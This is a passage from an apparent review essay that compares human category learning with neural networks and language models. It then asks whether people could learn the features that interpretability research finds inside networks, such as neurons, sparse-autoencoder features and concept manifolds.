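Kruschke's solution, published in 1992, was ALCOVE, the exemplar model that Nosofsky and Palmeri later applied to colours. ALCOVE is also a network, with one unit for each training item. A unit responds more strongly the more the current item resembles its training item, given the attention weights. Each unit is connected to both categories, A and B. For each category, the model adds up the units' activations, weighted by their connections to it, and it tends to choose the category with the higher total. After feedback, it adjusts both the connections and the attention weights to reduce the error.

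As with the striped discs, ALCOVE can learn to ignore the irrelevant dimension in the filtration task, so it learns that task faster than the condensation task, as people do. In the condensation task, ignoring line position would make the two rectangles of height 2 identical, although one belongs to category A and the other to B.

ALCOVE reproduces the human advantage only because Kruschke built the dimensions into the model and gave each one a weight. It shows how the advantage could arise, but not whether a network without these additions would have it.

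### The same tasks in deeper networks

Hanson, Roskan Caglar and Hanson (2018), in *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning*, trained a network with one more layer on the same rectangles. It learned the filtration task faster than the condensation task, even though it had no built-in attention weights. The network with a single middle layer again learned both at the same rate.

The extra layer had only three units, so the advantage may have come from compressing the information rather than from depth itself. Rubruck and colleagues' small networks also compressed the items early in training. The deeper network was otherwise a poor model of human learning, because it learned the rectangles much more slowly than people and stayed close to guessing for a long time before it improved.

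The researchers also used 20 computer-generated faces from two families. Each family was a category in the easier task, while each category in the harder task mixed faces from both families. The networks received the faces as 50-by-50-pixel images. Both networks, including the one with a single middle layer, learned the easier task faster, and so did the 31 students.

Hanson and colleagues' comparison is one of the few in which the networks had to start from pixels, but it is a weak test of attention. They describe the easier task as filtration, but the faces within its categories were also more alike. In a map based on people's similarity ratings, the average correlation between faces in the same category was 0.89 in the easier task and 0.65 in the harder one. A learner that simply confused similar faces would therefore also do better on the easier task.

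### A bias towards simple functions

Other researchers have looked for a preference for simple categories in neural networks before training. A network with two-valued inputs and a yes-or-no output represents a Boolean function, which assigns every combination of inputs to one of two categories. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, gave small networks random connection strengths 100 million times and recorded which function each one represented. Some functions came up again and again, whereas almost certainly none would have repeated if all functions were equally likely. The most frequent functions were simple, as measured by how far a compression method could shorten the list of a function's 128 outputs. A network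 with a middle layer showed a stronger bias than a single unit.

Mingard and colleagues proved part of the result for a single unit without a threshold. With n inputs, the number of input combinations the unit accepts is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. A unit with three inputs therefore has a 1 in 8 chance of accepting none of the eight combinations, compared with 1 in 256 for a function picked at random. Very lopsided functions are thus much more common than they would be by chance, and they have fairly short formulas because the formula can just list the few exceptions.

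This part of the bias can't explain the order of the six types, because each type has four members. Mingard and colleagues also found a bias towards simpler functions among those that accept the same number of combinations, but the size of this bias depended on how they drew the random connection strengths.

A random network hasn't learned anything. Its bias toward simple functions matters only if training tends to end at functions that are common among random networks, and Mingard and colleagues give some evidence that it does. Fausto Carcassi and Jakub Szymanik (2022) found a similar preference for simplicity in networks that learned Boolean concepts from scratch (cited in Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024, *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*).

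### Language models and the length of a rule

Language models can learn a category from examples in a prompt, without any change to their connections. Wang and colleagues tested this by using an invented word, "bnik", for number concepts. A prompt might say that Alice having 3 of 10 apples is not bnik, but having 10 of 15 is. After ten positive and ten negative examples, the model had to classify a new case.

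The researchers measured a concept's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest formula. "Less than 5" needs one operator and "between 5 and 10" needs three. As the number rose from one to five, the average accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2-72B fell from 90% to 74%, and that of Google's smaller Gemma 2 9B fell from 83% to 66%. The larger model made fewer errors, but its accuracy fell almost as much. Longer formulas are harder for both people and models, but nobody taught these particular concepts to people, so the experiment doesn't show that both find the same concepts hard.

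*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared large language models directly with the people who had learned "wudsy" in the study by Piantadosi and colleagues. The models received a description of each object in words, such as "medium blue rectangle". The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects.

| Learner | Rules that need only logical operators | Rules that also depend on other objects |
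|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

People and both models did worse when the rule depended on other objects. GPT-4 also had trouble with exclusive-or. It did not correctly state the rule "circle or blue, but not both" when the researchers asked for its rules. People also find this rule harder than "circle or blue".

A network can have similar average accuracy to people but make different mistakes. When Loo and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on the correct answers, its predictions explained 57.6% of the variance in people's answers to new lists of objects. Training it on people's answers instead raised this to 84.8%, a better fit than a rule-based model of the kind Piantadosi and colleagues had used. This shows that a network can learn to reproduce the difficulties people have, but learning to do the task well didn't make it reproduce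 all of them.

Some differences between people and Gemma remained even after Gemma was trained on people's answers. For example, people eventually did well on the rule "the same colour as another object", while Gemma stayed close to guessing.

### Choosing between two rules that fit

A preference for simplicity should be clearest when a simple rule and a complex one both fit the examples. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, showed GPT-4 labeled strings of five to seven zeros and ones. The two possible rules were to copy the first digit or to give the majority value of three particular digits.

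When the examples fitted both a majority rule and a simpler rule, GPT-4 mostly followed the simpler one on a new string where the two disagreed. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed with that rule more often. But the simpler rule always used the first digit, so GPT-4 may have favoured that position rather than simpler rules in general.

The researchers also trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of symbols. The probability of the next symbol depended only on the previous symbol in the simple sequences, and on the previous three in the complex ones. The complex description can also fit a simple sequence, but with three possible symbols it needs 54 free probabilities instead of 6.

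Deora and colleagues explain the networks' behaviour with a penalty for each free probability, as in the Bayesian information criterion. The complex description has nine times the penalty here, so it must fit much better to outscore the simple one. In these experiments, the preference for the simple description depended on what the networks had seen in training. Networks trained on both kinds of sequence showed it, but networks trained only on complex sequences did not switch to the simple description when it was enough.

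All the language models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what current models can do. If a model makes almost no errors on such short rules, researchers would need to test it on harder ones to see which rules are more difficult for it.

### Training a network to learn as people do

Training affects a network's preferences, so researchers have tried to make those preferences more like people's through meta-learning. In meta-learning, a network is trained on thousands of small learning tasks so that it can learn a new task from a few examples.

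In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) trained a neural network on 10,000 concepts drawn from the Rational Rules model, which favours short formulas. They then tested it on a widely used structure with five items in category A and four in category B. Its answers explained 95% of the variance in people's answers, while those of a network without the earlier training explained none. But the second network gave every item the same 52% chance of belonging to category A. It had learned almost nothing from so few examples, so its poor fit doesn't show that it and people find different categories hard.

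The practised network also reproduced most of the classic order of difficulty for the six types. Type II was harder than type III only at settings that treated many labels as possible mistakes. Marinescu and colleagues had built the preference for short formulas into the practice tasks, so this result shows that a network can have the human preference, but not that networks usually do.

Jagadish and colleagues used more realistic training tasks. They had Claude 2, a language model Anthropic released in 2023, generate about 10,000 of them, such as telling healthy food from unhealthy by its sodium, fat and protein content. They trained a small transformer on these tasks, then had it learn the six types. The table gives average error rates over six blocks of 16 trials, from *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*. It also covers a network trained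 only on artificial categories with straight boundaries, and Claude 2 itself, which was given descriptions of the shapes.

| Learner | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.6% | 12.7% | 21.6% | 23.1% | 23.0% | 30.0% |
| Network, realistic practice | 9.1% | 13.7% | 13.2% | 12.5% | 13.6% | 18.0% |
| Network, straight-boundary practice | 9.6% | 43.4% | 26.6% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
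| Claude 2 | 2.1% | 5.2% | 4.0% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 7.5% |

The network with realistic practice came closest to people's error rates, partly because the researchers had adjusted how randomly it answered to fit human data. But it learned faster than people and stopped improving after about four blocks. The network with straight-boundary practice had the same design but hardly learned types II and VI, so what a network practises on can greatly change which categories are hard for it to learn.

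From easiest to hardest, the average order is I, IV, III, V, II, VI for Claude 2, the network with realistic practice and the network with straight-boundary practice. Similarity predicts this order, and Nosofsky and Palmeri found it when people sorted colours. Jagadish and colleagues write that the network with realistic practice follows people's order of difficulty and that Claude 2 does not, but the averages don't support this contrast. For the network with realistic practice, the averages for types II to V are so close that their order may be due to chance.

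So none of the three shows the type II advantage that the Indiana students showed with shapes. As with people, though, type I is easiest for all three and type VI is hardest.

### Simple inputs and simple features

Even a strong bias towards simplicity wouldn't guarantee that people could learn a network's concepts. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity in terms of the network's own inputs, which may differ from the features people see.

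Suppose a network receives three facts about each shape in the six types:

- whether it is a square
- whether exactly one of "square" and "white" is true
- whether an odd number of "square", "white" and "small" are true

These facts identify all eight shapes, so the network has the same information as a person. But the number of mentions in the shortest formula changes:

| Category | In the features people see | In the network's inputs |
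|---|---|---|
| Type I, sorted by shape | 1 | 1 |
| Type I, sorted by size | 1 | 4 |
| Type II | 4 | 1 |
| Type VI | 10 | 1 |

A network biased towards categories with short formulas in terms of its inputs would learn type VI as easily as sorting by shape, and more easily than sorting by size. Its bias towards simplicity would be as strong as a person's, but different categories would have short formulas in its inputs than are simple for people.

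Most of the experiments avoided this problem by giving the networks features that people use. Loo and colleagues described objects by colour, shape and size, and the networks that learned the six types received the three features directly. The agreement these experiments found is therefore evidence about people and networks that start from the same description.

A network that classifies photographs starts from pixels. A rule about the brightness of one pixel is very simple to state in pixels, but a person would probably never notice it. People easily see that there is a dog in a picture, but it would take an enormous formula to express that in pixels.

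Hanson and colleagues' faces provide only two categories for comparing people with networks, and the easier category also had more similar members. A better test would teach many categories of photographs to people and to networks that start from pixels, then check whether the order of difficulty is the same for both.

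## Applying the measures to features found inside networks

Completing every step for one network feature gives a researcher several numbers and judgements, which may conflict. Two hypothetical features of a language model illustrate how to combine them.

The exception feature has a type V structure. It fires on formal messages, except those that are both urgent and about money, and on informal messages only if they are both urgent and about money. The twenty-cue feature is a weighted sum of twenty subtle properties of how a message is written, none of which has a name. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the cues have equal weights, each appears in half of all messages independently of the others, and the feature fires on messages with at least 11 of them.

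| Step | Exception feature | Twenty-cue feature |
|---|---|---|
| Features people perceive | formal, urgent, about money | unknown, perhaps a few of the cues |
| Can people state the rule? | yes | no |
| Shortest formula with and, or, not | 6 mentions | at least 110 mentions |
| Similarity ratio | 0.74 | 0.63 if people perceive all the cues, 0.92 if they perceive only four |
| Do the features have names? | yes | no |
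| Most to consider in one step | 2 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the best one-feature rule | 75% | 59% |
| Predicted outcome | most people soon sort by formality, and about half also learn the exceptions within 240 trials | most people stay below 70% and can't say how they decide |

The prediction for the exception feature comes from the type V experiment with drawings of bugs. Messages differ in many more irrelevant ways than the bugs did, so the prediction may be too optimistic. Telling people the rule should help a lot, because they would only have to check whether a message is urgent and about money, and then whether it is formal.

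The 75% in the table assumes that all eight combinations of the three features are equally common. If only 5% of real messages were both urgent and about money, the rule "formal" would agree with the network on 95% of real messages. A learner would see about 12 exceptions in 240 trials and have little reason to look for a better rule. The formula has six mentions in both cases, so a researcher should also report how often the best simple rule agrees with the network on ordinary inputs.

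The two similarity ratios are based on the assumption that each difference between two messages halves their similarity. For eight items, the ratio for type V was 1.53. It falls to 0.74 when there are many messages for each combination of the three features, because messages with the same combination add to the similarity within a category. The corresponding ratios are 0.50 for type I and 0.93 for type VI.

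If people perceived all twenty cues, the twenty-cue feature would score lower than the exception feature, so it should be easier to learn. If they perceived only four, the twenty-cue feature would be about as hard to learn as type VI. A researcher therefore needs to know which cues people perceive, but can't ask them about properties that have no names. Asking people to rate how similar whole messages are would help, because messages that share many cues should seem alike to people who perceive those cues.

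The predicted result in the table is poor because someone who has learned only a few of the cues can't do well. In a training set with equal numbers of members and non-members, a person who went with the majority of three cues would be right 64% of the time, or 68% with five. Naming the cues could help, since people could then count them on a score sheet instead of weighing them all at once. The prediction would also be wrong if the cues together gave an impression people already recognise, such as nervousness in the writer, because learners would then need only that one feature.

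### Neurons with one main job

A neuron's activations have a positive half and a negative half, each called a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. These figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job.

The measures predict that people would learn most of these main jobs quickly. If a few familiar words describe what a neuron responds to, the formula is short and its features have names. But this prediction is partly a result of how the jobs were identified, because researchers are more likely to see a single job in a neuron if they have words for it.

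Many neurons also develop small offshoots of their main function during training. In Cammarata's example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". For someone who has learned the rule about letters, "do it yourself" is an exception. Each offshoot adds at least one mention to the formula, and people who have found a rule that usually works may not look for the offshoots.

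The number of offshoots depends on the activation cut-off. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. With a high cut-off, the category is just the Titanic. A lower cut-off adds other voyages and steam engines, which makes the rule longer. But its parts share a theme, so they should be easier to learn together than unrelated properties. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Those percentiles are sensible cut-offs, with the two ends taught as separate categories.

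Some neurons seem to need a complicated rule only because the researcher has described the wrong thing. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron that makes a language model more likely to write "John", both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Sorting the prompts by topic requires a rule with two unrelated parts, but sorting them by which word comes next requires only one feature. An automatically written description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

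Even a neuron that responds to two unrelated things may be easy to learn. "Cat faces or the fronts of cars" is an odd category, but describing it takes only two mentions, and both parts have names. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples. On that definition, a neuron that fires on tigers and cars represents a single concept, which looks like two only because people have separate words for tigers and cars.

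Learning one neuron is very different from learning all the neurons behind a prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons a model has to keep for each token (a word or part of a word) to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. The number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. The measures of difficulty apply to one category at a time, so they can't show whether anyone could understand how so many neurons work together.

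### Features that split or absorb one another

When researchers give a sparse autoencoder a larger dictionary, a broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. In a related problem called absorption, a broad feature fails to fire on some cases because a narrower feature covers them. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might not fire on "snake" because another feature responds to snakes.

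Absorption turns a simple rule into a rule with exceptions. "Begins with S but isn't 'snake'" has two mentions, and every further absorbed word adds another. The exceptions may share nothing a learner could notice, in which case people would have to memorise them. It may be more useful to teach the broad concept and list the absorbed cases separately, since they probably reflect the autoencoder more than the distinction the network makes.

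When a feature splits into narrower ones, how hard they are to learn depends mainly on the non-members used for comparison. For example, a feature for mathematical text might split into one for algebra and one for geometry. People can easily tell geometry from recipes, but geometry is harder to tell from algebra because the two look more alike. The similarity ratio would show this difference only if the researcher chose non-members from the neighbouring feature as well as from random text. Tests of descriptions also need both kinds of non-members. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions against random text, a test that even a rather vague description might pass.

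Cammarata saw something similar in image networks of different sizes. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. A person who knows little about cars could easily learn the broad concept but might not perceive the differences that define the specific ones.

A concept may also correspond to several features that all have to fire. For one common type of sparse autoencoder, Zhang and colleagues proved when such a combination can pick out a concept exactly. The condition is that no non-member lies in the region between the concept's members in the space of activations. A person would then have to learn a rule that joins the features with "and", which people usually find easy if they can perceive the features. If non-members do lie between the members, the rule also needs an "or" or an exception. Zhang and colleagues expect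 this problem especially in hierarchies, where a narrow concept such as dogs has to be separated from the rest of a broader one such as mammals.

### Concepts on curved surfaces

Some concepts lie on curved shapes in a network, called manifolds, rather than along a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, represents the days of the week along a loop and colours on a curved surface, with neighbouring days and similar colours close together. Moving the model's activations from one day's position towards the next changed its answers smoothly, which suggests that the model uses this arrangement.

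A sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold with a few features that work together, or with many features that each respond to a small region. Bhalla and colleagues found that actual autoencoders mix the two. Many features overlap, and some respond to more than one region.

The prediction differs between these cases:

- **One region of a single dimension.** A feature for temperatures between 15 and 22 degrees needs two mentions, "above 15 and below 22". People could also call such temperatures "mild", so this should be easy.
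- **One region of several integral dimensions.** For a range of hue and lightness, the similarity ratio is the better guide, although a common name such as "pink" would help if it matched the boundary.
- **Scattered regions.** A feature for Tuesdays and Saturdays has a short formula, but a range of temperatures, a few shades of green and one month of the year would need a long one.

In the last case, learning the feature may be a waste of effort. Bhalla and colleagues warn that someone who examines one such feature by itself may find no meaning in it, or a false one. They add that several different sets of features can describe the same manifold equally well, so another training run may produce different ones. It would make more sense to recover the whole manifold first, for example by finding features that tend to fire together or to exclude one another. People could then learn to place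 items along it. But the measures of difficulty were made for sorting items into two groups, which is a different task from estimating a position.

### Category boundaries and typicality

People judge some members of a category to be more typical than others. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. If sparse-autoencoder features matched the properties people perceive, words for typical members should share more active features with the word for the category than words for atypical members do.

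Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with categories and typicality ratings from classic psychology experiments. They put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which features were active. The similarity of two words was the number of features active for both, divided by the number active for at least one. If "bird" activates 50 features and "robin" 40, with 30 in common, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5.

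When the researchers grouped words by this similarity, the groups matched human categories no better than groups based on the network's original activations. The results for typicality were worse, with the correlation between the ranking by shared features and people's ranking close to zero for most categories. The main results come from a very small model, Gemma 3 270M, but Chen Shani and colleagues had already found that language models' internal states reflect human category boundaries much better than typicality.

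In another experiment, Bolik and colleagues added up to five adjectives to a noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active for "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" is added. But some of them disappeared, and the changes in the features didn't match people's judgements of how much the concept had changed.

Shared features are therefore a poor substitute for human similarity ratings when calculating the similarity ratio. They are also a poor guide to which examples people will find typical, which matters to a researcher who wants to start training with clear cases. But the experiments compared whole sets of features and didn't test whether a single feature for birds responds more strongly to robins than to penguins, so they don't show how well people could learn an individual feature.

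### Could some concepts be beyond everyone?

All these predictions assume that people could somehow learn the concept. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi call a concept alien if a network depends on it but no explanation could make people understand it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they conjecture that networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They argue that attempts to understand networks depend on some version of this conjecture, but not that it is true. In the strongest version, people could understand everything important, given enough time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools.

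In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) take seriously the possibility that a language model represents and uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call such a distinction a xeno-representation. They argue that there are only countably many finite descriptions but uncountably many ways to divide a continuous space of activations, so most of the divisions have no description.

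A real network has a finite number of states, but a similar argument works for short descriptions. Twenty two-valued features allow 2¹'⁰⁴⁸'⁵⁷⁶ possible categories, but there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, so nearly all the categories have no description that short. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, however, that most possible divisions are arbitrary and that a network needn't use them. The random networks studied by Mingard and colleagues favoured functions that were simple in terms of their inputs, which makes the arbitrary divisions even less likely. The count therefore shows that xeno-representations are possible, but it is little evidence that networks have them.

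Pierucci and colleagues are more convincing when they worry that researchers may find familiar concepts because they look for them. To train a linear probe, for example, a researcher first has to label examples of a concept. Other methods need no labels, but researchers often count them as successful only if people can describe the results. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the representations a model can put into words are a small part of its internal activity, so asking a model to describe that activity may also leave out most of it.

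The sorting experiments give this worry some support. People usually settled on one property when sorting drawings. If researchers do the same with a network feature's top examples, they may count the feature as a familiar concept when that property is only part of what the feature responds to.

Some of the neurons that Cammarata's group doesn't understand might also be candidates. If 2–4% of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token were also unexplained, that would be about 6,000 to 11,000 neurons. This is only a rough illustration, since the percentages come from another model. An unexplained neuron may also just need more study.

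Category learning also shows that "no human concept" can mean that people lack a name for a distinction, cannot state its rule, or cannot recognise its members even after long practice. Only the last comes close to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean by alien. Pierucci and colleagues would look for structures that recur reliably and affect the model's behaviour, but where attempts to describe them give weak or unstable results. A category of striped discs with a diagonal boundary could meet those conditions, even though people can learn it.

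Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Broken expectations" describes these cases only roughly. A researcher could train people on labelled examples and test whether they classify new ones as the network does. If they did, the feature wouldn't be alien, even if no one had a better phrase for it.

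The optimists can point out that people often learn categories they have no word for. For example, the four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess concepts learned from positions and moves even though the concepts were hard to label. Nearly all the Indiana students learned even type VI when they had enough trials. People can also get past a memory limit by regrouping features or writing down intermediate results.

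The pessimists can point out that these successes involved either few features or experts who had studied the subject for years. People struggle to relate even five variables at once, while a network can use thousands of properties that people don't notice. This is evidence against people learning a network's concepts unaided, but not against the strongest form of the conjecture, which allows tools.

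The conjecture therefore can't be tested until someone specifies which aids are allowed and what people must be able to do with the concept. A person with a score sheet could reproduce the twenty-cue feature perfectly by recording twenty measurements and adding them up, and a person with a computer could reproduce any network feature by running the network. Matching the network's answers this way doesn't show understanding. A fair test would also choose features by their effect on the model's behaviour, before anyone tries to describe them, and then teach those features to people.
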